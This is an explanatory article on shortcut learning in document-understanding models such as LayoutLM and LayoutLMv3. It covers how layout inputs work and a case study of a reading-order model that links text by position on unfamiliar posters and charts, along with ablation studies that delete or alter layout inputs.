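# Shortcut learning in document-understanding models: reliance on layout and failure on unfamiliar documents

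## How document models combine text and position, and what a shortcut is

Document understanding is the branch of machine learning that turns forms, receipts, invoices and reports into structured data, with labelled fields such as a form's date or a receipt's total. Companies long did this work by hand or with rules written for one page design at a time. Since about 2020, a common tool has been the text-and-layout model, a neural network pre-trained on millions of scanned pages. It takes as input the words of a document and their positions, and sometimes the page image as well. In this field, layout means the position and size of each piece of text on a page.

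Layout helps because designers use position to convey meaning. For example, they put the total near the bottom of a receipt and an answer beside its question. But a model trained on pages of one design can learn where the total usually is without learning what makes an amount a total. It will then score well only while the total stays in that place. Researchers call a rule that relies on position in this way a shortcut.

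Much of the research on shortcut learning concerns compact models that researchers fine-tuned between 2020 and 2024, most with a few hundred million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) or fewer. Vision-language models, which take the page image and generate text or markup, now do many of the same jobs. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era: From Specialist Models to Unified Models* (2026) surveys this shift. The compact models are still worth studying because position enters them as a separate input that an experimenter can delete or alter on its own.

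### From scan to labels

An invented renewal form from a swimming club has two lines under a heading, "Date of birth: 3 June 1988" and, below that, "Valid until: 14 May 2021". Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) at Microsoft Research Asia built LayoutLM, one of the earliest text-and-layout models. It would process the form as follows.

First, a character-recognition program finds the words and returns a bounding box for each one, which is a rectangle given by its left, top, right and bottom coordinates. Suppose the scan is 850 pixels wide and 1,100 high, and the box for "Valid" is (85, 220, 136, 242). LayoutLM rescales every page to a grid that runs from 0 to 1,000 in both directions, so that positions are comparable across pages of different sizes. The box for "Valid" becomes (100, 200, 160, 220).

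Next the model turns each word into an embedding, a learned list of numbers (768 of them in the smaller version of LayoutLM). Xu and colleagues started from BERT, a text-only language model, which already adds to each word's embedding a second one for the word's place in the sequence. They added four more, one per coordinate. The model looks these up in two tables: X for left and right, Y for top and bottom. Leaving out a marker that BERT uses to tell one input text from another, the vector for "Valid" as the ninth word is

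word("Valid") + order(9) + X[100] + Y[200] + X[160] + Y[220].

This is a plain sum. What the word means and where it stands end up in the same 768 numbers.

The vectors then pass through the layers of a transformer, the standard architecture of modern language models. Each layer updates every word's vector with a weighted mix of the others, and the weights come from an attention score for each pair of words. In the notation of Wang, Jin and Ding (2022), in *LiLT*, a related model, the score for words i and j is

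α(i, j) = (x_i W^Q)(x_j W^K)ᵀ / √d,

where x_i and x_j are the two vectors, W^Q and W^K are learned matrices and d is the size of the projected vectors. Now write each x as a word part w plus a position part p. In the first layer, and setting normalisation aside, the product splits into four terms: word with word, word with position, position with word, and position with position. The fourth term is the same whatever the words are. If training makes it large, "14 May 2021" will draw on whatever stands immediately to its left, whether that is "Valid until:" or a telephone number. LiLT has this split built in. It runs text and layout through separate streams and, at each layer, adds the layout stream's score to the text stream's.

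Finally, a small classifier tags each word as the beginning, inside or end of an entity, as a single-word entity, or as none of these. It should tag "Valid" as the beginning of a question and "until:" as its end, and "14", "May" and "2021" as the beginning, inside and end of an answer.

Xu and colleagues pre-trained LayoutLM on about 11 million page images by selecting 15% of the words, hiding most of those, and having the model guess them from the rest. The position of each hidden word stayed visible, so the model got a lot of practice at using a word's position to guess the word. This is useful to learn about documents in general, but it can also become a shortcut.

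### Word boxes and segment boxes

LayoutLM gives each word its own box. In *LayoutLMv3*, Huang, Lv and colleagues (2022) gave all the words of a segment the same box, because those words usually belong together in meaning. A segment is a run of words treated as one unit, usually a text line found by the character-recognition program. Wang and colleagues did the same in LiLT because some character-recognition programs return no finer boxes.

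| Word | Word-level box | Segment-level box |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100, 200, 160, 220 | 100, 200, 220, 220 |
| until: | 170, 200, 220, 220 | 100, 200, 220, 220 |
| 14 | 300, 200, 320, 220 | 300, 200, 430, 220 |
| May | 330, 200, 370, 220 | 300, 200, 430, 220 |
| 2021 | 380, 200, 430, 220 | 300, 200, 430, 220 |

The right-hand column contains grouping as well as position. The three identical boxes indicate that "14", "May" and "2021" form one unit, and the model has this information before it processes any of the words. The quality of the information depends on who or what drew the segments. A recognition program might merge the whole line into one segment, so that all five words shared one box and position could no longer separate question from answer. An annotator who already knows the right grouping will draw boxes that reveal part of the answer.

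LayoutLMv3 also differs from its predecessor in how it uses the page image and relative position. It shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 196 square patches, which become inputs alongside the words. At that size, a line of print on the club's form would be four or five pixels high, so the patches convey the look of the page far better than its wording. The model also adds terms to the attention score that depend on how far apart two elements are, so relative position affects attention directly.

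The base-size LayoutLMv3 scored 90.29 on a benchmark of scanned forms, compared with 79.27 for LayoutLM. Huang and colleagues cautioned that segment boxes may help on this benchmark, so scores from models with and without them are not directly comparable. The image probably explains little of the difference, because in a smaller-scale comparison a version with only text and layout scored 88.64 and the complete design scored 89.78.

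### Tasks, scores and datasets

That benchmark, FUNSD, supplies the standard definitions of two tasks. In entity labelling, which papers often call semantic entity recognition, the model marks which words form a question, an answer, a header or something else. In entity linking, it decides which entities belong together. Jaume, Ekenel and Thiran (2019), in *FUNSD*, give the example of a form with the question "Registration No." and the answer "533". The two boxes have the same top edge, the second begins 18 pixels to the right of where the first ends, and a link joins them. In a third task, reading-order prediction, the model decides which segment a person would read directly after a given one. On the club's form, "3 June 1988" follows "Date of birth:", but on a two-column page the next segment may be underneath, with an unrelated one to the right. A false link is a predicted connection between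 two elements that do not belong together.

The usual score for all of these is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the model's predictions that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the true items that the model finds. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), given here on a scale of 0 to 100. Suppose a form has 10 true links and a model predicts 12, of which 9 are right. Precision is 75, recall is 90, and F1 is 2 × 75 × 90 / 165, or about 82.

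F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. For the first FUNSD linking system, Jaume and colleagues fed every possible pair of entities to a small network. The network found 99.2% of the true links, but it also predicted about 47 false links for each true one. Its precision was therefore 2.1% and its F1 was 4%.

FUNSD is small. It has 199 scanned forms, 149 for training and 50 for testing, with about 9,700 labelled entities, and some of the labels are wrong. Jaume and colleagues took the forms from an archive of tobacco-industry documents from the 1980s and 1990s and tried to exclude forms that looked alike. The forms also belong to the larger scanned collection on which LayoutLM was trained. Xu and colleagues therefore call FUNSD "in-domain" for their model, and a good score on it reflects performance on familiar kinds of documents.

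Two other datasets, CORD and SROIE, consist of receipts. *CORD* (Park, Shin and colleagues, 2019) has 1,000 from Indonesian shops and restaurants, 800 of them for training, with 30 kinds of label such as the name, count and price of an item. SROIE comes from a contest that Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe in *ICDAR2019 Competition on Scanned Receipt OCR and Information Extraction*. The task is to extract four fields (company, date, address and total), and researchers usually train on 626 receipts and test on 347. *Improving Information Extraction on Business Documents with Specific Pre-Training Tasks* (2023) reports that most of the test layouts also occur in the training set. The winning entry in the contest corrected its readings against a word list from the training receipts and picked out the fields with hand-written text patterns. It scored 90.49, so a system can score well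 on this dataset using only surface regularities, in wording as much as in position.

The remaining two use questions in ordinary language. *DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) has 50,000 questions on 12,767 page images from industry archives. *InfographicVQA* (Mathew, Bagal and colleagues, 2021) has 30,035 questions on 5,485 infographics from 2,594 web domains. The infographics mix text with charts, maps and drawings.

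### What makes a rule a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of a shortcut, a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. Shortcuts differ from ordinary overfitting, in which a rule solves the training examples but fails on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on this new in-distribution data but fails out-of-distribution, on data of a systematically different kind where the intended rule still gives the right answer.

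In their toy example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify these pictures equally well by shape (the intended rule), by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. It learned location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the arrangement changed.

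Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in an image and so location does not affect its decision. Text-and-layout models, by contrast, receive each word's location as a separate input of four coordinates.

The same thing can happen with a template, a fixed page design that many documents share, like one shop's receipts or the club's renewal form. The rule "the expiry date is the lower of the two dates" is correct on every copy of the current form, and so is the rule "the expiry date is the date beside the words *Valid until*". Testing on more copies can't distinguish the two rules, but testing on a redesigned form can.

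A model can also fail on new documents without having learned a shortcut. It may fail on a foreign receipt because character recognition garbled the text or because the vocabulary is new to it, and in those cases the intended rule would have failed too.

### Predictive cues and available cues

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a cue that help explain why a model might learn to rely on position even when the wording is a better guide. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the right label. Availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from its input.

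Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 of the club's forms and must decide which of the two dates on each is the expiry date. Choosing the lower date is right on 900 forms; the other 100 are an older version with the lines the other way round. Using the text cue is right on 980, but the cue is harder to extract because the model has to treat "Valid until", "Expires" and "Renew by" as equivalent and match each to its date. To use position, the model only has to compare two heights that are already in the input.

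If the two cues err independently, both are right on 882 forms and both are wrong on 2. They disagree on the other 116, where the text is right 98 times and position 18 times. So nearly nine forms in ten contain no information about which cue to trust. A model that comes to rely on position early gets 900 forms right, and only a small minority of forms produce errors that could correct it. On an ordinary test it scores 90%, while a model that reads the text would score 98%, and few people would investigate that gap. If the two lines were swapped on every form, the model that relies on position would score 10% and the one that reads the text would still score 98%.

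Hermann and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data, where they could control how reliable and how available each cue was. Each example contained two hidden quantities, and the sign of each indicated the class with a chosen reliability. They made one quantity more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. When the core cue was right 90% of the time and the other was right 85% of the time but amplified 64-fold, networks relied on the less reliable cue more than a statistically optimal classifier would. This bias was greater in deeper networks and almost absent in linear ones.

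They also derived a rule for an idealised two-layer network, which is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product a × μ, where a is the amplification and μ is the predictivity expressed in standard deviations of a normal curve. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 98% of the time has a μ of 2.05. On the club's forms, then, the network would be more sensitive to position once position's amplification was more than 2.05 / 1.28, or 1.6, times that of the text. This figure is only an illustration, because the proof relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but little indication of its size. A twelve-layer transformer on real forms also differs from the idealised network.

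None of these experiments used documents, but the design of text-and-layout models gives reason to expect position to be highly available in them. Hermann and colleagues count repetition of a cue as a form of amplification, and LayoutLM adds four position vectors to every word, while segment boxes give every word in a line the same rectangle. Only experiments on trained text-and-layout models can show whether they overuse position.

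Such experiments need care, because layout is often the right evidence. A reader can't tell from "14 May 2021" alone which question it answers, but can find out by looking to its left. Xu and colleagues make the same point with "Passport ID:", whose value is much more likely to be to the right or below than to the left or above. Some questions are directly about position. InfographicVQA gives "What is written at the top left corner" as an example.

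*ICDAR 2021 Competition on Document Visual Question Answering* (2021) reports the reverse failure in methods that used only text. They did well overall because running text dominates the contest's documents, but did markedly worse on questions that depended on layout, handwriting or graphics.

A benchmark gain from adding layout therefore doesn't show whether a model finds an answer because it is beside its question or because it is where answers usually appear. On FUNSD, BERT scored 60.26 using text alone, while LayoutLM, at almost the same size, scored 78.66 using text and layout. Layout may not account for all of that gain, because LayoutLM had also trained on millions of pages from the collection that contains FUNSD. After a single pass over 500,000 pages, the same design scored only 63.13.

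Hermann and colleagues address this by using the optimal classifier as their baseline. When two cues are correlated, some reliance on the weaker one is statistically correct, so they count only reliance beyond the optimal classifier's as bias. Nobody can compute the optimal classifier for real forms, so the practical substitute is a page where position and meaning point to different answers and the task clearly calls for meaning, such as the club's form with its two lines swapped. A model that then picks the date of birth has relied on position instead of the relevant words. A model that finds the correct date by its position beside "Valid until:" is also using layout.

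## Case study: a reading-order model trained on scanned forms

Pages on which position and meaning suggest different answers also occur naturally. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Layout Reading Order as Ordering Relations for Visually-rich Document Understanding*, trained a text-and-layout model to predict reading order on scanned forms, then looked at its output on receipts, posters and a bar chart. They concluded that the model relies too much on layout and too little on the words. That conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports, which is one figure with eight panels and a short commentary in an appendix. It is still a good first case because the errors are concrete and the model is simple enough to follow from input to output.

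### Reading order as a set of links

Most earlier systems output reading order as a single sequence containing every word or segment on the page. This works for a page of a novel, but on a poster with two blocks of text side by side, a person may start with either, and if the dataset records only one order, the other counts as wrong. Watermarks and page headers have no natural place in the sequence, and a table cell can naturally be followed by either the cell to its right or the cell below it.

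Zhang and colleagues instead record reading order as a set of pairs. The pair (i, j) is in the set if a person would read segment j immediately after segment i. A segment can have several successors or none. The only restriction is that following the pairs from one segment to the next can never lead back to a segment already visited, so the pairs form a directed acyclic graph.

A price list might have "Adult" and "£6" in its top row and "Junior" and "£3" in its bottom row. Its links could be Adult → £6, Adult → Junior, £6 → £3 and Junior → £3. Reading row by row and reading column by column are both consistent with all four links, but a single sequence could record only one of these orders.

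Zhang and colleagues also define a wider relation, which holds when segment j comes anywhere after segment i. In one of their examples, a person reads the question "SUBMISSION DATE", then other text, then the answer "SEP 15", so only the wider relation contains the question and answer as a pair. The model in the case study predicts immediate succession. Predicting these pairs is harder in one respect than predicting a sequence, because n segments have n! possible sequences but up to 2^(n²) possible sets of pairs.

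To train the model, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called ROOR from a revised version of FUNSD's 199 forms. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Pre-trained Text-and-Layout Models from an Entity-Centric Perspective* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) had introduced this revision, in which each segment occupies a single row. Two domain experts independently marked the links on every form and settled their disagreements by discussion. In tables with grid lines, they did not link the last cell of one row to the first cell of the next, and they also left out jumps between columns.

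ROOR has 10,662 segments and 10,967 links, or about 54 segments and 55 links per form. With roughly one link per segment, much of the reading order must be close to an ordinary sequence. Zhang and colleagues report that 23.76% of the segments are involved in non-linear reading order. They define such a segment as one with exactly one predecessor and exactly one successor, but that describes the linear case, so they presumably meant the opposite.

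### How the model scores a pair

The model is LayoutLMv3 with a small scoring layer on top. Each token (a word or a piece of one) enters with its bounding box, and LayoutLMv3 returns a vector for it. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in segment i gives a single vector h_i for the segment. Two learned projections then turn this into a query and a key, each 128 numbers long:

q_i = W_q h_i + b_q

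k_i = W_k h_i + b_k

The score for a link from i to j is the dot product s_ij = q_i · k_j, and the model predicts a link wherever s_ij is above 0.

Suppose each query and key had two numbers instead of 128. On the swimming club's form, let the query for "Date of birth:" be (2, −1) and the key for "3 June 1988" be (1.5, 0.5). The score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the model predicts a link. If the key for "Valid until:" is (−1, 1), the score is −3 and the model predicts no link. The score from "3 June 1988" back to "Date of birth:" uses the query for "3 June 1988" and the key for "Date of birth:", so it can be negative even though the forward score is positive.

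Few pairs are links. A form with 54 segments has 54 × 53 = 2,862 ordered pairs and about 55 links, so a model that never predicted a link would be right about 98% of the pairs. The training loss compensates for this:

L = log(1 + Σ e^(s_ij) over non-links) + log(1 + Σ e^(−s_ij) over links)

The first sum grows when a non-link gets a high score, and the second grows when a true link gets a low score. Because each sum has its own logarithm, the thousands of non-links do not outweigh the few dozen links. A true link with a score of 2.5 adds 0.08 to the second sum, while one with a score of −3 adds 20.

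The final step treats every pair separately. It does not enforce the acyclic rule or limit how many successors a segment can have, so one false link does not prevent another.

The loss also doesn't favour links that the model predicted from the words. The vector h_i mixes words with positions, so if positions are enough to get the training links right, the words need not contribute much. An earlier experiment suggests that positions are often enough. *LayoutReader* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) trained a model that outputs a sequence, using 500,000 page images whose true order came from the underlying Word files. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the version with words and boxes scored 0.9772, the version with boxes alone scored 0.9718, and versions with words alone scored at most 0.3119.

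The old tobacco-industry forms in ROOR are messier than Word documents, so the text may matter more on ROOR. Zhang and colleagues do not report a version of their model that uses only bounding boxes, which would have tested this directly.

### Scores on forms

| Model | Word-level F1 | Segment-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LayoutReader | – | 9.44 |
| Token Path Prediction | – | 42.96 |
| ROOR model, base size | 90.26 | 68.60 |
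| ROOR model, large size | 93.01 | 82.38 |
| Agreement between the two annotators | – | 99.28 |

The first two rows show older systems that output a sequence. Zhang and colleagues retrained them on ROOR, using one sequence consistent with the links for each form. These systems can't give a segment two successors, so their output format accounts for some of the gap.

The word-level scores are higher mainly because the word-level task is easier. ROOR's 31,297 words fall into 10,662 segments, so there are 20,635 places where one word follows another inside a segment, almost twice the number of links between segments. The segment-level scores are more relevant to this case study. Annotators agreed almost completely, which indicates that the task is well defined on forms, but the large model still scores 17 points below their level of agreement.

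*Rethinking Reading Order* (Wang, Hu and Dahlmeier, 2026) confirmed these results by training the same design again, with segment-level scores of 67.97 for the base size and 80.49 for the large one.

When Zhang and colleagues kept the words the same but gave each one its own box instead of its segment's box, the large model's segment-level F1 fell from 82.38 to 76.04 and the base model's from 68.60 to 63.00. These drops of about six points show that both models use layout and are sensitive to whether the boxes cover words or segments. This isn't evidence that they rely on layout too much, since a person ordering 54 scattered phrases would use their positions too.

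### The eight panels

The figure shows the large model's links on eight pages or parts of pages. Two are a whole document and a table from scanned forms like those in training. The other six are out-of-distribution: a receipt, a table without grid lines from a receipt, three posters and a bar chart.

On the scanned document and the receipt, the model linked related pieces of text that were separated on the page, and it kept headers, footers, seals and watermarks separate from the main text. It also handled a poster with a branching reading order and linked the cells of the scanned table correctly. Zhang and colleagues report that the model produces few false links in tables, unlike other models that predict relations between elements, which they attribute to the quality of ROOR's labels. They do not give false-link rates for their model or the others.

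The model did worse on two of the three posters, one ordinary and one with decorative lettering. On both, it tended to link an element to the nearest element on its right, whether or not the two were related.

In the bar chart, a type of graphic absent from its training data, the model linked elements at the same height as if they were cells in the same table row. Zhang and colleagues count these links as false.

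The receipt's table appears among both the successes and the failures because the model recognised it as tabular but divided it in two. The split comes where the type becomes larger and the boxes stop lining up with those above. The change in layout may explain the split, but the wording may well have changed at the same place, since receipts often list items first and then print the totals in larger type. A person might also see the totals as a separate block.

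### A rule that works in a table and fails in a chart

On the posters and the chart, the model behaves much as if it links each box to the closest box that overlaps it in height and begins to its right. This rule can work well on one layout and fail badly on another. Suppose the swimming club publishes its membership figures both as a table with one row per age group and as a chart with vertical bars, using the same six pieces of text in each. In the chart, each group's name is under its bar and its number is just above the bar. Coordinates are left, top, right and bottom, on the same grid of 0 to 1,000 as before.

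| Text | Box in the table | Box in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 100, 300, 180, 320 | 100, 700, 180, 720 |
| Adults | 100, 340, 170, 360 | 250, 700, 320, 720 |
| Seniors | 100, 380, 180, 400 | 400, 700, 480, 720 |
| 42 | 300, 300, 330, 320 | 125, 500, 155, 520 |
| 65 | 300, 340, 330, 360 | 270, 408, 300, 428 |
| 41 | 300, 380, 330, 400 | 425, 504, 455, 524 |

In the table, "Juniors" occupies heights 300 to 320. The only box level with it on the right is "42", which begins 120 units away, so the rule links the two. It also links "Adults" to "65" and "Seniors" to "41". All three links are correct, though the rule misses any that run down the columns.

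In the chart, the rule links "Juniors" to "Adults", the closest box to its right at 70 units away, and "Adults" to "Seniors" in the same way. The junior and senior bars are almost equally tall, so "42" and "41" overlap in height and the rule links them too, skipping the adult bar in between. None of these three links joins a group to its number. If the intended links join each name to its number, precision on the row links has fallen from 100 to 0 with no change in the wording.

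In this example, a model cannot tell from the words alone that there are 42 juniors and not 65. It needs the layout, where "42" is directly above "Juniors". The words can still hint at which layout rule to apply, because "Juniors", "Adults" and "Seniors" are the same kind of thing, and a name is more likely to lead to a number than to another name. The rule fails on the chart because it suits the layout of a different kind of page. This complicates the diagnosis, since the mistake is a bit different from using layout where the model should have used text.

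One of the successes, the low rate of false links in tables, may come from the same rule of linking to the right that produces the false links on posters, since that rule works in table rows. The branching poster and the joining of separated text are better evidence that the model does more than link to the right. Even these results could depend on richer layout cues, such as alignment, type size or distance from the edge of the page.

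### Other explanations for the errors

Zhang and colleagues chose the panels because they were interesting, and they give no counts. Every panel with a reported error is out-of-distribution, which is consistent with a shortcut, but the model also makes many mistakes on forms. If precision and recall were about equal, an F1 of 82.38 would mean roughly ten false links and ten missed ones on a form with 55 true links. No panel shows any of these mistakes. They might also be nearest-on-the-right errors, or they might be something else, so we can't tell whether this kind of error becomes more common on unfamiliar pages.

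The paper gives only F1 for reading order, so it is also unclear whether the model predicts too many links or too few. Xie, Zhou and Song (2025) report precision and recall for a related case in *PharmaShip*. They trained the Chinese base version of LayoutLMv3 to predict reading order on Chinese pharmaceutical shipping forms, from a set of 161 that they had labelled in the same way as ROOR. At segment level, its precision was 62.64 and its recall 81.51, for an F1 of 70.84, close to the base model's score on ROOR. The forms have about 108 true links each, so at those rates the model would find 88 of them, miss 20 and add 53 false ones per form.

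So a model of this design can predict many false links even on the kind of form it was trained on. Xie and colleagues attribute the difficulty to unclear segment boundaries and long-distance links on dense pages, but they do not report how many false links run to the nearest neighbour. Their training method may also have contributed. They found that the public ROOR code overfits towards predicting no relation, so they rebalanced the linked and unlinked pairs. They describe this correction for entity labelling and linking. If they also applied it to reading order, it would have encouraged the model to predict more links, both correct and false.

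It is also hard to decide which links are false. ROOR's annotators labelled only forms, so the researchers judged the links on the posters and the chart themselves. Their judgment is probably safe for two unrelated pieces of text on a poster, but it is more debatable for a chart, since some people would read along the axis first ("Juniors, Adults, Seniors") and look at the numbers afterwards. The near-perfect agreement of 99.28 on forms can't be assumed for charts.

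Wang and colleagues, who reproduced the model, also question the labels on the forms. They argue that human annotators favour links between neighbouring elements and neglect connections across the document, and that models trained on those links learn the same preference. As evidence, they had the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o propose its own links. When GPT-4o was given the text, the boxes and the page image, its links matched the annotators' poorly (a segment-level F1 of 27.47) and were longer, with an average distance of 15.14 against 11.84. A large LayoutLMv3 nonetheless did slightly better at entity linking when given these links than when given the human ones (79.72 against 78.94). It did slightly worse (77.89) with links that GPT-4o proposed from the text and boxes alone.

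A gain of less than a point, which became a loss when GPT-4o worked without the image, is weak evidence that the human links are at fault. The two sets may serve different purposes, because a question and its answer can be far apart while immediate succession is local almost by definition. But the argument does weaken the charge of over-reliance, because a model that prefers nearby segments has learned something true about this task. The trained model's links in the same comparison had an average distance of 11.90, almost the same as the annotators'. The close match is unsurprising, since that average appears to cover all 199 forms, including those used for training, but it gives no sign that the model links to nearer elements than people do on forms. If the model does use a shortcut, it does so when choosing among several nearby segments.

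### The missing control

To show that the model ignores the words, an experimenter would have to change the words and keep the boxes in place. Suppose the texts "Adults" and "42" in the club's chart were swapped, with all six boxes left where they are. The closest box to the right of "Juniors" would then contain a number that could belong to it. A model that uses the words should give the link from "Juniors" to that box a higher score than before, whereas a rule that uses only boxes must give it the same score, because no box has moved. Repeating this over a few hundred pages would measure how much the words affect the scores. Zhang and colleagues report no such test, so their panels show that certain links are wrong but not what the model used to produce them.

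The opposite control keeps the words and moves the boxes. *Reading Order Inference for Complex Document Layouts* (Hakim, Gogawale and colleagues, 2026) includes this control in a study of pages where the next line to read is often not the nearest one. Its main examples follow the *Glossa Ordinaria*, a historical layout in which commentaries wrap around a central text. The researchers reflected some of the pages left to right or top to bottom while preserving the intended order of the text. Results changed by up to 8 percentage points for a version of LayoutReader that takes both words and boxes, and by less than 1 for the researchers' own text-based method. This would be an informative test for the ROOR model too, because a model that had only learned to go right should do badly on a page reflected left to right.

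The same study suggests how much the words could have helped. For each line, Hakim and colleagues list as candidate successors all the lines below it and all those that begin to its right. A small language model then scores how predictable each candidate's text is given the line before, and BERT scores whether the candidate is a plausible continuation. The scores don't depend on distance, although position does limit the candidates. On the wrap-around pages, this method recovered 95% of the true successors, compared with 50% for a standard geometric method that repeatedly cuts the page along its white gaps.

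Here the intended rule still works when the simple geometric one does not. However, Hakim and colleagues filled their historical page designs with running prose from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books. Half a sentence of prose narrows down what comes next far more than "Juniors" does. Their result makes it plausible that using the words more would fix errors on a poster with paragraphs of text, but it is much weaker evidence that this would help on a chart made up of names and numbers.

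### Whether the model could see the page

The model may also have lacked information that a person looking at the page would have. LayoutLMv3 can take the page image as an input, but Zhang and colleagues include only the text and the boxes in their encoder equation and their formal statement of the task. However, they end their commentary on the panels by suggesting that the model could make better use of text and vision features, which would be odd if it had no image. They never state whether they supplied one.

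The 2026 reproduction doesn't settle whether the original model used the image. Its equation for this model also lists only text and boxes, and its scores came within two points of the originals. Scores that close would be expected if neither model used the image, but also if the image made little difference, as in the comparison by Huang and colleagues on FUNSD, where adding it raised F1 by about one point.

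If the model received no image, its failure on the bar chart is weak evidence of a shortcut. Without the bars and the axis, a chart is a scatter of short texts, some in a neat row. A person given only the six texts and boxes in the example above might mistake the row of names for a table header. Reading a chart as intended starts with recognizing that it is a chart, and a model without the image can't do that, so its failure would not count as a shortcut.

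The receipt's table is less affected because it has no grid lines that an image would show, and its larger type already appears in the input as taller boxes. The poster has a different problem, because character recognition often misreads decorative lettering. If the recognised words were garbled, the model had little besides position to use.

That leaves the ordinary poster as the figure's best candidate for a true shortcut. Its words were among the model's inputs and were presumably legible, but the model still linked unrelated elements. However, this is only one page, and exchanging the texts as described above would show whether the words influenced those links.

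## Experiments that remove or move the layout input

*Do-GOOD* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2023) altered the words, the boxes or the page image given to five fine-tuned models: LayoutLM, LayoutLMv2, LayoutLMv3, LiLT, and BROS, which encodes the positions of words relative to one another. The tasks were entity labelling on FUNSD, question answering on DocVQA, and sorting scanned pages from RVL-CDIP into 16 categories, such as letters and budgets.

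### Deleting one input at a time

He et al. fine-tuned LayoutLMv3 in the usual way. Then, on the test pages only, they deleted the layout embeddings, the image embeddings, or both, and always kept the words.

| Inputs at test time | FUNSD (F1) | RVL-CDIP (accuracy) | DocVQA (ANLS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, layout and image | 90.29 | 95.44 | 78.76 |
| Words and layout | 90.18 | 57.07 | 78.82 |
| Words and image | 29.87 | 77.05 | 78.76 |
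| Words only | 28.65 | 18.07 | 78.82 |

ANLS, the usual score on DocVQA, gives partial credit to an answer that is a few characters off.

On FUNSD, deleting layout severely hurt performance, while deleting the image made almost no difference. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) also found that the image mattered little, but layout did not stand out as much from the other inputs. They blanked out small groups of inputs to LayoutLMv3 in turn and recorded which ones affected its predictions most. On FUNSD, image patches made up a negligible share of the most influential tenth of inputs, while words, word order and boxes had similar shares.

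Removing the layout input left the DocVQA score unchanged to two decimals, both with the image and without it. He et al. suggest that the wording is enough to answer most of the questions, which is plausible for a dataset with so much running text. But such an exact tie is suspicious, because the test set has 5,188 questions and deleting an input that a network uses even slightly should change a few answers. Perhaps the bounding boxes never reached the model in these runs.

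### Deletion compared with retraining

The fall from 90.29 to 29.87 overstates how much layout contributes, because a model can score much higher than 29.87 from the words alone. In training, every word vector that LayoutLMv3 received had a position mixed into it. A vector without a position is unlike any input it was trained on, and its output may go wrong for that reason alone.

Saifullah and colleagues show that the damage from removing an input depends on what replaces it. Replacing the layout input with a vector of zeros disrupted LayoutLMv3 less than replacing it with the embedding of a padding marker. Both replacements remove the same information, so the researchers attribute the extra damage to unfamiliarity and use whichever replacement does the least harm.

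Another solution is to train a model without layout from the start. *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks* (Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues, 2023) reports that RoBERTa, a text-only language model, scored 80.64 on a cleaned version of FUNSD. RoBERTa scored only 67.47 in the experiments of Saifullah and colleagues. Both scores are more than twice LayoutLMv3's score with its layout and image inputs removed.

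The contrast is starker on RVL-CDIP. LayoutLMv3 classified 18.07% of pages correctly when given only words, while the RoBERTa model that Saifullah and colleagues trained on words classified 90.05% correctly. The deletion test therefore greatly understates how useful wording is for distinguishing document types, such as letters and budgets.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Deficiencies of Pre-trained Text-and-Layout Models*, ran both kinds of test on the same models. They removed the segment boxes but kept each word's own box, either at test time only or in fine-tuning as well. EC-FUNSD is the revised version of FUNSD that ROOR is based on, in which segments and entities no longer coincide by construction. GeoLayoutLM is a text-and-layout model with extra pre-training on geometry.

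| Model and dataset | Segment boxes throughout | Word boxes at test time only | Word boxes in fine-tuning and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 (base), FUNSD | 90.85 | 22.75 | 81.06 |
| GeoLayoutLM, FUNSD | 91.10 | 19.47 | 81.70 |
| LayoutLMv3 (base), EC-FUNSD | 82.30 | 50.53 | 79.74 |
| GeoLayoutLM, EC-FUNSD | 83.62 | 38.04 | 82.38 |

In the middle column, the models still had the correct position of every word, in finer detail than before. Yet LayoutLMv3 scored 22.75 on FUNSD, lower than the 29.87 that He and colleagues measured with no layout input. Each team trained its own copy of the model, so the seven-point difference may mean little, but the score can clearly fall this far without any loss of information about position. A model that has learned to end an entity where the box changes will be badly misled when the box changes at every word.

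Deleting an input from a trained network shows how far the network depends on that input in its usual form, while retraining the network without it shows how well it can do the task anyway. On FUNSD, LayoutLMv3 loses 68 points when its segment boxes are deleted but only 10 when it is retrained without them, so the trained model depends heavily on an input it could mostly have managed without. Either a shortcut or a convenient, legitimate cue would produce this pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't show which one the model has learned.

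Retraining can also remove the text instead of the layout. In *LDP*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a model that takes the page image and the boxes, and pre-trained it on pages whose print they had made unreadable. It scored 86.95 on FUNSD without any recognised text and 88.23 with it. It may have learned some wording from the images in fine-tuning, where the print was legible. Even so, layout and appearance seem to be enough for most of the score on FUNSD, and RoBERTa's results show that a model can also get much of it from wording. A high score on this dataset is therefore not enough to tell whether a model relied on wording or on layout and appearance.

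Existing models do use the words, however. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LiLT on English forms and tested it on forms in seven other languages. Its scores fell markedly as they made the print on the test pages less readable.

### How to merge or move a box

Deleting the layout gives the model an input that no real page could produce, so He et al. also altered the boxes while keeping a position for every word.

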